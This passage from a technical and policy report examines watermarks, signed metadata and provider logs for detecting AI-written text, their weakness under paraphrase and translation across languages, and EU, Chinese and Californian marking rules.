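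*Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts the whole invisible sequence of characters that encodes the manifest at the end of the text. The code comes from Encypher, a company that says it wrote C2PA's text specification. It also covers C2PA version 2.4, which adds methods for source code and web pages. On a web page, the credential sits in a part of the file that readers don't see, so copying the visible text leaves it behind.

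Ordinary copying can break even the plain-text version. The credential sits at the end of the article, so someone who copies only the first three paragraphs leaves it behind. Copying only the last paragraph keeps the credential, but the check fails because the hash covers the whole article. Adding a greeting above the pasted text can also make the check fail. Encypher's code also reports an error if a document contains two credentials, which would happen if someone combined two signed passages.

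The scheme also adds a lot of hidden text. A 5,000-byte credential would add 5,000 invisible characters, more than the number of visible characters on a 500-word page.

Constable and Hadley argue that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, though they think it is unlikely to disrupt searching or display. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed that software display a misplaced selector as a missing character, usually an empty box. They are concerned about security because hidden characters can conceal instructions to an AI system. In *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the Unicode Consortium says that earlier wording on variation sequences was not completely clear and revises it. If software makers follow the proposal, a signed text would end in thousands of empty boxes, which most people would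 delete.

### Marks made of look-alike and invisible characters

A provider can also hide a mark in the characters of a finished text. Software swaps some letters for look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a", or inserts characters that take up no space, at positions set by a secret key. This needs no access to the model, so anyone can mark a text this way, including text a person wrote.

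People already treat odd characters as evidence of AI. In April 2025, the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models were putting unusual space characters in long answers. The characters looked like ordinary spaces and remained when the text was pasted into Google Docs. People took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues measured how much information a text can carry in alternative letter forms and invisible characters, using the same 1,012 sentences in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. If a letter has k possible forms, including the ordinary one, choosing among them carries log₂ k bits, so a letter with eight forms carries three bits. Each gap between characters can also be left empty or hold one of four invisible characters, which adds about 2.3 bits. In Arabic script and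 several South and Southeast Asian scripts, two of the four would change how letters join, which leaves three options and about 1.6 bits per gap.

English had a capacity of 7.09 bits per character and Khmer 2.14, a 3.3-fold difference. Script explained 96% of the variation between languages. Mandarin's capacity differed by only 4% between simplified and traditional characters. Capacity varies by script mainly because Unicode contains many extra versions of Latin letters, including wide forms for East Asian typesetting and styled forms for mathematics, but hardly any for scripts such as Tamil or Bengali.

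Among the 11 languages in Latin script, capacity had no detectable relation to how well resourced a language was. Across scripts, lower-resource languages had less capacity, because they tend to use scripts with few look-alikes. But 20 of the 24 scripts had only one language in the study, so the data can't fully separate the effect of script from the effect of resources.

Copying text can widen the gap in capacity between languages. Nemecek and colleagues assumed that copying removes invisible characters but keeps look-alike characters, which is pessimistic because some programs keep both. Under that assumption, Khmer lost 74% of its capacity and Swahili 33%, and the gap between the best and worst languages grew to 8.5-fold. To detect 95% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, the detector then needed about 2 characters of English or Persian but 93 of Lao.

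Those lengths are so short because the detector had the unmarked original to compare with. Without it, the detector can't identify which letters the software could have swapped, so it would need more text. A provider that keeps the originals already has a log, which it could search for the text without relying on hidden characters.

Many programs clean up characters automatically, and security software looks for look-alike characters because criminals use them to imitate web addresses. A combination of standard clean-up steps reduced detection of the mark to chance in all 40 languages. Nemecek and colleagues didn't test retyping or translation, but either would remove the mark, even if the wording stayed the same, because keyboards and translation programs produce ordinary letters.

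### Searching a provider's log

A search of a provider's log can still match reworded text to the original because it looks for the closest stored text instead of an exact copy. Krishna and colleagues proposed this kind of search as a defense against their own paraphrasing program and tested two ways of measuring closeness.

One way is to convert each text into an embedding and compare the embeddings. The other is to find the stored text that shares the most words with the suspect text, giving rare words more weight, and then to calculate

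overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in suspect text + words in stored text)

If the log contains "The weather today was cold and grey", the paraphrase "It was a grey, chilly day" shares two words with it, so the overlap is 2 × 2 / (7 + 6), or about 0.31. The round-trip translation "The weather was cold and grey today" has an overlap of 1, because word order doesn't matter. The German translation "Das Wetter war heute kalt und grau" has an overlap of 0, because it shares no words with the original.

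The table shows how often each method detected answers of about 300 tokens after thorough paraphrasing, at a false positive rate of 1%. The log held 9,000 answers from GPT-2 XL, Meta's OPT-13B and GPT-3.5.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log search by shared words | 95.2% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Log search by embedding | 75.4% | 76.4% | 84.6% |
| Green-list watermark | 55.8% | 51.4% | not tested |
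| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 32.7% | 21.6% | 38.1% |

The word search probably did so well because even a thorough paraphrase keeps many names, numbers and technical terms. These words carry little of a watermark, but they are very useful for finding the right text among thousands. The impossibility results also apply less to log searches, which can work even if AI prose is indistinguishable from human prose because they compare the suspect text with particular stored texts.

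A log of 9,000 answers is small, so Krishna and colleagues repeated the test with two databases of 15 million outputs each. As the databases grew from one million outputs to 15 million, the share of paraphrased passages that the word search detected at a 1% false positive rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of Project Gutenberg books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia. Sadasivan and colleagues found in their tests that repeated paraphrasing weakened this kind of search, although each round also takes the text further from its original meaning.

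The detection rate for paraphrases falls as the log grows because every stored text is another chance of a false match. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1% with 15 million stored texts, the average chance of a false match with any one of them must be below about 1 in 1.5 billion. This requires a higher similarity threshold, which more paraphrases fail to reach. The detection rate probably falls more for encyclopedia articles than for fiction because many of the articles cover similar subjects in similar terms.

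A commercial log would be far larger. At five million requests a day, which Krishna and colleagues called a conservative estimate in 2023, it would hold 1.8 billion texts after a year. If the Wikipedia rate kept falling by 9.6 points with every fifteenfold increase, it would be about 63% at that size. This projection from two points is crude, and better search methods might slow the decline. A teacher who knows when students received an assignment could limit the search to that period. One week at the same volume is 35 million texts, not much more than in the test.

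Short texts are also difficult for a log search. With a database of two million outputs, the search detected fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when given only 20 tokens. The detection rate rose steeply with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens, so a long paragraph is enough.

### Matching a translation to its source

Krishna and colleagues' word search would rarely match a translated text to its source, since the two would share only names, numbers and a few borrowed words. A multilingual embedding could in principle connect a German article to its English source. But their embedding search did worse than the word search even within English, and it would have to distinguish the right source from many other texts on the same subject. It would also work less well for languages with little training text, which embedding models represent less accurately.

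Another option is to translate the suspect text back before searching the log, as STEAM does before testing for a watermark. This might work better for a log than for a watermark, because a word search matches words regardless of their order. The thorough paraphrases in Krishna and colleagues' tests changed roughly 60% of the words, and the word search still found nearly all the paraphrases. The round-trip translations in the *ChainMark* tests changed somewhat more, but some of the changed tokens had only moved, which wouldn't affect a word search. A back-translation may keep enough of the wording for a match, at least in languages with good translation programs. As with STEAM, though, trying several possible original languages would raise the chance of a false match.

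### False matches

Two people can write similar texts without copying. In the question-answering test, Krishna and colleagues set the threshold using human answers to the same questions, so the 1% false positive rate allows for some of this similarity. But the log held only three AI answers to each question. If ten thousand students ask a chatbot about the causes of the First World War, the log will hold ten thousand answers, and an honest student's essay is much more likely to resemble one of them. As with a classifier, the provider has to measure this risk, which may be different for common and obscure essay topics.

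Some matches are correct but misleading, because the log may contain famous human texts that the model reproduced from memory, such as the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data to recognise such cases.

Proofreading causes a similar problem. If a student asks a chatbot to fix the commas in an essay, the output is almost entirely the student's own work. A log search would still find an almost perfect match, even though a watermark detector would probably find nothing. Anyone could also plant another person's article in the log by asking the model to repeat it.

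If the provider stores requests along with outputs, it can resolve many of these cases. The request would show that the student had supplied the essay, or that a journalist had asked for a translation of their own column. A watermark can't make this distinction, so a log can give a fairer answer, but only if somebody reads the conversation.

### Privacy and coverage

Storage is a minor obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would fill about five terabytes a month, which would fit on a portable hard disk. They also estimated that searching a month's outputs once would take 130 seconds on a laptop, and a provider's servers would be much faster.

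Privacy is a more serious problem, because a search result can reveal what someone else asked. Suppose a manager suspects that an employee used a chatbot to write a resignation letter. The manager could submit a guess at the letter to the search, and because the search tolerates rewording, the guess wouldn't have to be exact. A watermark detector doesn't create this risk, because it needs only the text and the key.

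Krishna and colleagues propose several safeguards: giving access only to trusted users such as teachers, limiting the number of searches, removing personal details, and answering only yes or no. A yes-or-no answer protects other users' conversations, but it prevents an accused student from seeing the supposed source and showing that the match is false. An independent reviewer who could see both texts would reduce that problem, with some loss of privacy.

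A log also works only while the provider keeps the text. In 2023, OpenAI stored conversations for at least 30 days, even for users who had opted out of having them saved. A log kept for only 30 days would miss an essay that a student submitted two months after generating it. Keeping everything for years would improve detection but would also expose more private conversations in a breach. If users can have their conversations erased from the log, they can avoid detection by it without rewriting the text.

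Each log covers one provider, so a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student used would have to send the essay to several companies. If someone rewrites Gemini's text with ChatGPT, OpenAI's log would contain the new version word for word, even if Google's search no longer found a match. But no provider logs the output when someone paraphrases or translates text with a program running on their own computer, or generates it there with an open model.

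## What multilingual tests leave out

Researchers compare detection methods using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of texts with agreed ways of scoring. The standard benchmarks for watermarks are in English. Those for classifiers cover more languages, but few include translation. Researchers can therefore mostly only guess how well either method works on, for example, an article translated from Polish into Greek.

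### Languages and kinds of rewriting

In *WaterBench*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared four watermarks on eight tasks in English and one in programming code. They first adjusted the watermarks to be equally easy to detect, so that none could score better just by distorting the text more. In *Mark My Words*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) measured how many tokens a detector needs and whether altering the text defeats it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *MarkLLM*, a toolkit that runs many such tests, though they concede that it lacks He and colleagues' translation test. The table adds two later studies that do cover other languages.

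| Watermark test | Languages | Rewriting | Text length | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues (WaterBench) | English, code | None | A few words to about 260 | Detection and false positive rates at z above 4 |
| Piet and colleagues (Mark My Words) | English | Several alterations | Measured as a result | Tokens needed for detection |
| Pan and colleagues (MarkLLM) | English in its examples | Deleted words, synonyms, two paraphrasing programs | Chosen by the user | Detection rate, F1 |
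| Mohamed and Gubri | English into 17 others | One or two translations | Varied | AUC, detection at 1% false positives |
| Nemecek and colleagues (2026) | 11 | None | 100–200 tokens | AUC, detection at 1% false positives |

*Watermark under Fire* (2024) tests 12 watermarks against 12 ways of removing them, but does not test languages other than English. *Who Gets Flagged?* reviews seven benchmarks for text, image, audio and video watermarks. Only the audio benchmark, which covers 25 languages, reports results by language.

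Classifier benchmarks covered more languages from the start. *MULTITuDE* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2023) collected news articles in 11 languages, and *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports results on MULTITuDE data in 18. M4, also from 2023, has seven languages, though Wu and colleagues point out that most of its non-English text comes from a single kind of source. RAID has more than six million texts, all in English.

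| Classifier test | Languages | Rewriting | Compared by length | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macko and colleagues (MULTITuDE) | 11 | None at first; added in 2024 | No | F1 at a default threshold, some AUC |
| M4 | 7 | None | Yes | Accuracy, F1 |
| RAID | English | Paraphrasing, small alterations | No | Detection at 5% false positives |
| Wu and colleagues (DetectRL-X, 2026) | 8 | Three kinds of paraphrasing, round-trip translation | Yes, 64–512 tokens | Best F1, F1 at 1% false positives |

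Some newer benchmarks concentrate on one region. Macko and Kopal cover Central European languages, *IndicDetect* (2026) covers Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) covers Hindi.

Even the broader tests omit many of the EU's official languages. Mohamed and Gubri's experiments include 11 of the 24, counting English and three that appear only in a side experiment. They leave out Bulgarian, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Hungarian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese, Romanian, Slovak, Slovene and Swedish. DetectRL-X includes five of the 24. Wu and colleagues also left out watermarks, because outsiders can't access the inner workings of commercial models. None of the benchmarks in either table can therefore show whether a watermark or a classifier does better on the same translated text.

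### English sources, single translators and small models

The EU has 24 official languages, so there are 24 × 23 = 552 directions in which an AI-written text could be translated. A test that starts from English can cover at most 23 of them. It would not cover a French company that has a chatbot write in French and then translates the result into German. Al Ghanim and colleagues started from four languages but had to use different models for different languages.

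Most studies also rely on one translation program. He et al. used GPT-3.5, Mohamed and Gubri mainly used Google Translate, and Al Ghanim et al. used OPUS-MT. When results for a language differ between two of these studies, the cause could be the translator, the model or the watermark. STEAM's better results with DeepSeek showed that the translator can matter a lot.

Outside researchers don't have the keys to deployed watermarks, so they watermark the output of open models instead. Tu and colleagues and Piet and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters. Nemecek and colleagues used models with at most 12 billion, apart from a small pilot with 72 billion. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, which are often more certain of the next word and so leave less room for a watermark. Fernandez and colleagues had two models from the same family add a watermark to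 computer code by rewriting it. At the highest temperature they tried and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 41% of the versions from the 8-billion-parameter model and none from the 70-billion-parameter one. Code is an extreme case, but the problem may persist in prose.

Classifier benchmarks can include text from commercial models because classifiers don't need a watermark key, but that text goes out of date. DetectRL-X appeared in 2026 with text from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) had to rely on a multilingual collection whose AI text comes from 2023 models.

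### Scores that hide errors

Some metrics make a useless detector look good. On MULTITuDE, DetectGPT labelled every text as AI and was 89% accurate, because eight in every nine test texts were AI-generated. The classifier with the best F1 wrongly flagged 26% of human texts at its default threshold. That figure combines 11 languages, so the rate was probably higher in some of them.

An AUC alone can mislead because it counts performance at thresholds nobody would use, but a detection rate alone can also mislead by making a badly set threshold look like a failure of the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues tested Unigram, a watermark with one fixed green list, on a model from Google's Gemma family. With one threshold for all 11 languages, the detector found no watermarked text in any of them, although the average AUC was 0.986. Some of the unmarked texts used to set the threshold had drifted into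 the wrong language and scored so high that they raised the threshold from 4.5 to 14.1. Without those texts, the detection rate was 98.7%.

Few tests check the quality of the rewritten text. Removing a watermark matters little if the translation is unintelligible, because nobody would publish it. A fluent reader could judge the quality, but most studies use a program. Al Ghanim and colleagues first tried perplexity, found that it did not work across languages, and had GPT-4o mini score the texts instead. Tu and colleagues compared their own AI judge with three people and found substantial agreement, but only in English, which doesn't establish that an AI can judge text in other languages, such as Estonian.

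Automated measures can also give conflicting results. Nemecek and colleagues used three, each on a scale where 1 means the watermark did no harm. For one green-list watermark in Hindi, the measure based on perplexity gave at least 0.65, while a measure that compares the full set of watermarked texts with the unwatermarked ones gave 0.12. Fernandez and colleagues say that human evaluation remains essential across languages.

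### What providers publish by language

Sander and colleagues at Meta come closest to a developer's report broken down by language. They compared marked and unmarked answers to 2,000 questions in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. The answers came straight from the model, so the comparison doesn't cover translated or reworded text. English is the only EU language it includes.

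OpenAI gives detection rates for textGrain by subject and length, and Mistral gives them for answers of 256 tokens. Those figures don't show whether either mark works as well in Greek as in English. Providers could easily test this, at least for unedited text, by generating as many marked answers as they need in each language and running their own detectors on them. The official guidance so far gives them little reason to do so. Puccetti, in the study for the European Commission, defines reliability as consistency across different scenarios, and gives purposes and domains as examples but not languages.

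### Why each language needs its own false positive rate

An average false-positive rate can hide a very high rate in one language. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human texts in 23 languages and 12.5% in the 24th, its average is 1%. People writing in the 24th language would be 25 times as likely as other writers to be falsely accused.

Classifiers need separate measurements because they rely on style. Resetting the threshold of Ozaman's Kazakh-trained classifier using other human-written Kazakh texts lowered its false positive rate from 9.5% to 1.3%, and from 21.7% to 2.3% on 50-word passages. The stricter threshold also lowered the detection rate for one Kazakh model's texts from 78% to 33%, though that figure is based on only 27 passages.

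A watermark's false positive rate is calculated, but a provider still has to check it against real text. Fernandez and colleagues found that counting each repeated sequence only once may not make the calculation accurate, because some sequences are common in nearly every text, and a key that favours them gives unmarked text high scores. They tried 50 keys for each watermark and tokenizer, kept the one whose scores best fitted the theory, and checked it on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A key that passes this check in English could still fail in Tamil, where a few word fragments make up much of the text, so a provider would have to repeat the check for each language.

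Text length also affects the false positive rate. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) considers a detector that averages its score over all tokens. On long texts, its threshold is set 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1% false positives. With a quarter as many tokens, the average has twice the standard deviation, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the false positive rate rises to 12.2%. Real detectors can depart from this pattern. With a threshold set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token human texts, while a basic predictability test flagged 1%.

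A detector's false positive rate also depends on the kind of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used thresholds that gave 1% false positives on benchmark text, but found higher rates on real web pages. The errors clustered on particular sites, probably because the classifier was reacting to page templates.

### How many human texts a test needs

To measure a false positive rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

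n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

independent texts. For a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000025 ≈ 1,500.

| False positive rate | Margin | Texts per language | Texts for 24 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | about 1,500 | about 37,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | about 15,000 | about 370,000 |

Most tests are far smaller. *TripPattern* (2026) follows earlier watermark studies in sampling 500 texts per dataset. If a detector wrongly flags 5 of 500, its true false positive rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. MULTITuDE has about 300 human texts in most of its languages. The multilingual test in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* set its threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate but used only 7 to 72 texts per language, too few to check that rate.

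*IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas, follows a stricter rule. To set a threshold for a given false positive rate, it requires enough human texts to expect at least 25 false positives, which means 2,500 texts for a 1% rate and 25,000 for 0.1%. Its calibration set has 80,000 human documents. Measuring a detection rate takes far fewer texts, since 400 marked ones are enough to estimate any rate to within about five percentage points.

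Finding that much human writing is difficult. Wu and colleagues accepted only texts published before 2022, which rules out chatbot output but not machine translation, as Ozaman's check of the Kazakh collection showed. The model a classifier uses for scoring may also have been trained on old texts, which would make them look more predictable than new human writing. EU legislation exists in nearly all 24 languages, but it is formal and mostly translated, so a rate measured on it may not hold for student essays. Paying people to write new texts under supervision would avoid these problems, but at half an hour per text, 37,000 texts would take about 18,000 hours, or roughly eleven years of full-time work for one person.

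Watermark detectors are easier to test for false positives because the test text doesn't have to be written by humans. A false positive is any flagged text whose words were chosen without the watermark key. Testers can therefore use anything published before the provider started watermarking, including output from older chatbots, as long as it resembles the text the detector will be used on.

### What a sound test would look like

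A sound test would translate text from each language into every other, including both Finnish into Greek and Greek into Finnish. One model should write all the texts, because otherwise differences between models could be mistaken for differences between languages. Several translators should then translate each text into the target language and back again. Translating 400 texts in each of the 552 directions with DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost only about $5,000 at the prices Mohamed and Gubri report.

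A smaller test could use six languages and 30 translation directions. Nemecek and colleagues found that detection gaps tend to follow language families, so six languages from different families would probably be more informative than French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian and English. But their study covered only one language in six of its eight families, so the pattern needs confirming.

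Researchers should compare watermarks that are equally strong before any rewriting, as Tu and colleagues did, and control for text length. The same passage may take 200 tokens in English and 400 in Greek, so one set of texts should have the same number of tokens in every language, and another should have the same content.

The main results should be detection rates at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, with a separate threshold for each language. If an English text ends up in German, the threshold has to come from unmarked German. Researchers should set each threshold on one group of texts, check it on another, and report the margin of error. They should also put human-written texts through the same translators to see how often people who translate their own work would be flagged.

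Tests need to count people who write in a second language separately. *Who Gets Flagged?* describes research in which students used AI only for permitted editing. The essays of non-native English speakers had stronger watermarks because the AI changed more of their words.

Speakers of the target language should judge whether each translation keeps the meaning and reads well enough to use. If two speakers each spent three minutes on every translation, with 50 translations per direction, all 552 directions would take about 2,800 hours. Researchers could then report detection separately for the translations the speakers found acceptable.

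Researchers could do all of this without the companies' help, except test the deployed watermarks. For that, a provider would have to run its detector on the researchers' texts or let them use it. *Who Gets Flagged?* goes further and proposes making the publication of error rates by language a condition of deployment.

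## What the law requires and what it can realistically require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act sets a general standard, but European law doesn't specify what detection rate a watermark must reach in each language or how much rewriting it must survive. A voluntary code of practice and guidelines from the European Commission, both from mid-2026, add detail.

### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) covers providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text. They have to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains the four terms:

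- A method is effective if it finds the provider's own marks and so lets people tell AI content from other content.
- It is reliable if it does this accurately under normal conditions, across the kinds of content that the system produces.
- It is robust if it stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- It is interoperable if people can detect AI content whichever technique a provider used to mark it.

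The provider must both mark the text and offer a way to detect the mark, but nobody has to show readers the result unless they ask for it. The Act requires that people receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content, and the Commission interprets this as the moment when someone decides to check a text and opens the detector.

The duty does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing, that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, or that the law authorises for fighting crime. Puccetti noted in January 2026 that the Act doesn't define assistive use, and suggested that it might mean standard editing and grammar corrections to human-written text. The guidelines also exclude single words, captions, source code (including its comments) and messages that only machines read. The duty still covers text that mixes human and AI writing.

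A translation program may not have to mark its output, because Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has an exception for systems that leave the meaning alone, and a good translation keeps the meaning even though it replaces every word. Conventus Law's summary of the draft guidelines gave translation software as an example of a single-purpose tool that Article 50(2) covers. The final version exempts AI translations, according to *EU AI Act Update*, a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. On that reading, a dedicated translation service can leave its output unmarked, but Claude still marks a translation of the same page because it watermarks whatever it writes.

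Technical feasibility does not depend on an individual provider's staff or budget, although a provider can point to costs disproportionate to the benefit. Providers do not have to use methods that are not yet on the market, and the state of the art does not include experimental research. A watermark designed to survive translation, such as X-SIR, is therefore probably not compulsory today. It could become compulsory, because the European Commission expects providers to adapt their methods as accepted practice improves.

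Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) and McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* report. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The guidelines are not binding. They apply only once the European Commission has formally adopted them in all language versions, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July.

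### What the Code of Practice asks of text

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the general standard into specific measures. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the Act, but it gives national authorities an agreed list of things to check.

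The Code requires text inside a file, such as a PDF or Word document, to have both a signed record in the file's metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues expect that threshold to fall as methods improve.

In English, 200 tokens is about 150 words, longer than many product reviews, emails and social media posts. The guidelines exclude only much shorter items, such as single words and captions. A 100-word review therefore falls under the Act, but a company can leave it unmarked and still follow the Code.

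A threshold counted in tokens also represents a different amount of content in each language. If Greek takes twice as many tokens as English, a Greek text would need a watermark with only half as much content. This may not help Greek readers much, because the extra tokens are mostly pieces of words. The model has little choice about how to finish a word, so these tokens carry little of the watermark. Companies with different tokenizers could also disagree about whether the same paragraph is long enough to need a watermark.

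Classifiers and provider logs are optional. The Code's drafters did not consider classifiers mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. They think logging may suit text, but they do not accept it as a provider's only method. According to Freshfields, an earlier draft from December 2025 required logging "where necessary".

A provider must offer its detector for free, though a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups never pay. The detector must not keep a copy of submitted text. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older marks, and a provider that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities.

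The European Commission wants detection to be available to anyone who may come across the content, but the Code lets providers restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts because the results may be misleading. The restriction must end once better methods become standard, though the Code sets no date. Until then, the public can check an AI-generated image or a signed PDF but not a paragraph pasted into an email.

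### Paraphrase, translation and languages in the Code

In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues list the ordinary alterations that marks should withstand. For text, these include synonym replacement, look-alike characters, paraphrasing and "translation cycles", which presumably means round trips. The list does not mention one-way translation, which is harder to withstand because it removes nearly all of a watermark, while a round trip leaves part of it in place. But the list ends with "etc.", so an authority could still ask about one-way translation.

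The Code requires marks to keep their "intended performance levels" to the extent technically feasible, but it sets no minimum detection rate for any of these alterations. In OpenAI's figures for textGrain, detection fell from 92% to 17% after synonyms replaced a quarter of the words. Under this standard, an authority could call that a failure of robustness, and OpenAI could reply that no mature text watermark does much better.

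Providers test their own marks against internal benchmarks until the EU's AI Office endorses common ones. They have to measure accuracy on content of varying length, size, diversity and semantics, a list that does not expressly include language. Under the Code, they should also test in conditions "representative of real-world use". A chatbot with many Greek or Estonian users therefore arguably needs tests in Greek and Estonian, although the wording leaves providers plenty of room to test mostly in English. Authorities can request the documentation, but the public has no right to do so.

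The Code protects metadata from removal much more than it protects watermarks. If someone uploads a file with a signed record, the provider should keep that record where feasible, and its terms of use have to forbid deliberate tampering with metadata. Signatories also may not sell or advertise tools whose purpose is to defeat machine-readable marks of any kind. This rule does not cover ordinary paraphrasers or translators, because they have another purpose. A wider ban would cover programs that millions of people use honestly.

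### The Commission's expert study

Puccetti compared five methods for the Commission. Earlier sections covered four of them: watermarks, signed metadata, provider logs and classifiers. The fifth is structural marking, in which a developer alters a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its output carries a faint statistical signal. The table shows the main ratings.

| Method | Accuracy | Dependence on length | Editing that lowers accuracy | Dependence on subject | How easily outsiders can imitate the mark |
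|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Very high | Mild | A moderate share of words | Some | With considerable expertise |
| Structural marking | High | Noticeable | A moderate share of words | Some | With a large set of examples |
| Signed metadata | Near perfect | None | Any change | None | Not without the private key |
| Provider log | Very high | Mild | A large share, but under half | Little | With considerable expertise |
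| Classifier | High | Noticeable | A moderate share of words | Some | With a large set of examples |

No method does well on everything. Puccetti attributes this to a conflict between making marks hard to remove and making them hard to forge. A watermark that survives honest editing also survives malicious editing, while a digital signature fails after any edit. Using both does not fully solve the problem, because someone can strip the signature, change the text and leave the watermark.

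The Code asks that marks withstand paraphrasing and that providers measure how well their systems recognise tampering with a mark. A signed file can meet the second demand, but a watermark in free-form text can't, because adding one "not" hardly changes a score based on hundreds of words.

The ratings are one expert's judgement, and some already look doubtful. Puccetti finished the study in January 2026, before OpenAI published its results for textGrain. In those results, changing only 10% of the words, a small share rather than a moderate one, cut detection from 92% to 66%. The rating for logs may be too low, since Krishna and colleagues could still find about 95% of texts by searching a log after paraphrasing had changed roughly 60% of the words, although their log was small. Puccetti also considers watermarks usable in texts as short as 30–50 words, while the Code's drafters settled on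 about three times that length.

For general-purpose chatbots, Puccetti recommends watermarks and metadata, with logs and classifiers as possible additions. For sensitive documents, such as AI-written medical reports, he recommends metadata. This is sensible for a hospital because it can keep files intact as they move between systems, and forged reports are a greater concern than paraphrased ones.

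### China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. Chatbots and writing tools have to add a visible label to the text and a hidden one to the metadata of any file. Watermarks are encouraged but optional. Platforms have to check uploaded files for the hidden label, and people who post AI content have to declare it. The measures also forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously or supply tools for doing so. They cover more people than the EU's rule, but the compulsory marks on text are easier to lose. Even if the wording stays the same, both labels can be lost when someone copies two paragraphs from the middle of an answer.

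California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to give the public a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment set the start date at 2 August 2026. The law therefore requires public detection only for media in which marks are more durable, and not for text, where providers might be unable to deliver it.

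The EU does require visible labels on some text, under Article 50(4). The duty falls on whoever uses an AI system to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so most newspapers can avoid the label. Where it does apply, rewording the text to evade a detector doesn't remove the duty, which depends on what the publisher knows.

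### A minimum standard for marking at the source

Marking at the source is already compulsory in the EU, and it works best on text that people copy without changing much. Google measured a slowdown of about half a percent and no meaningful change in user ratings. The large providers that signed the Code have accepted the duty, although parts of the industry opposed earlier drafts that demanded several layers of marking, and did not want logging to be expected.

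If lawmakers went further and required marks to survive translation, providers couldn't comply on present evidence. Even the best watermark that Schäfer and colleagues tested went undetected in half of the German translations and more than half of the French ones. A company facing such a rule might strengthen its mark until the prose suffered, or stop offering its model in the EU.

A minimum detection rate for unedited text is more realistic. Mistral reports that its detector catches 91–95% of 256-token answers at a 0.1% false positive rate, so a minimum of around 80% at that length should be achievable for ordinary prose. Speculative decoding speeds up generation but can weaken the mark, so some providers might have to accept slower answers to reach the minimum. Companies measure their marks on different texts and models, so a legal minimum would first need a common test.

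### Publishing detection rates by language

The Code already requires providers to measure their error rates. A further duty could require them to publish the results for each official EU language, before and after a fixed set of rewrites. A fact-checker in Athens would then know whether to give any weight to a negative result on a Greek text. Authorities could also use the figures to judge whether one company's mark is much less robust than its competitors'.

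The computing cost is small. Suppose a provider generates 400 marked texts in each of the 24 languages and puts every text through a light paraphrase, a thorough paraphrase, a one-way translation and a round-trip translation. The round trip takes two translations, so each text needs five rewriting steps, or 48,000 in total. At about one cent per step, close to the highest price Mohamed and Gubri paid for translation, the total is roughly $500. Having people check that the rewrites are still accurate and readable would cost more. If two speakers of each language each checked 50 texts per type of rewrite, at three minutes per text, the work would take 480 hours.

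Providers would also need unmarked texts in each language to measure false positives, but older published text will do.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, named public reporting as one of four areas where the Code's second draft needed strengthening. Under the final Code, providers still share most results only with the authorities. Companies may dislike public comparisons, and they can object that published figures help people choose the kind of rewrite that damages the marks most. That objection is weak for figures on broad categories of rewriting, since Anthropic and OpenAI already warn publicly that translation and paraphrasing weaken their marks.

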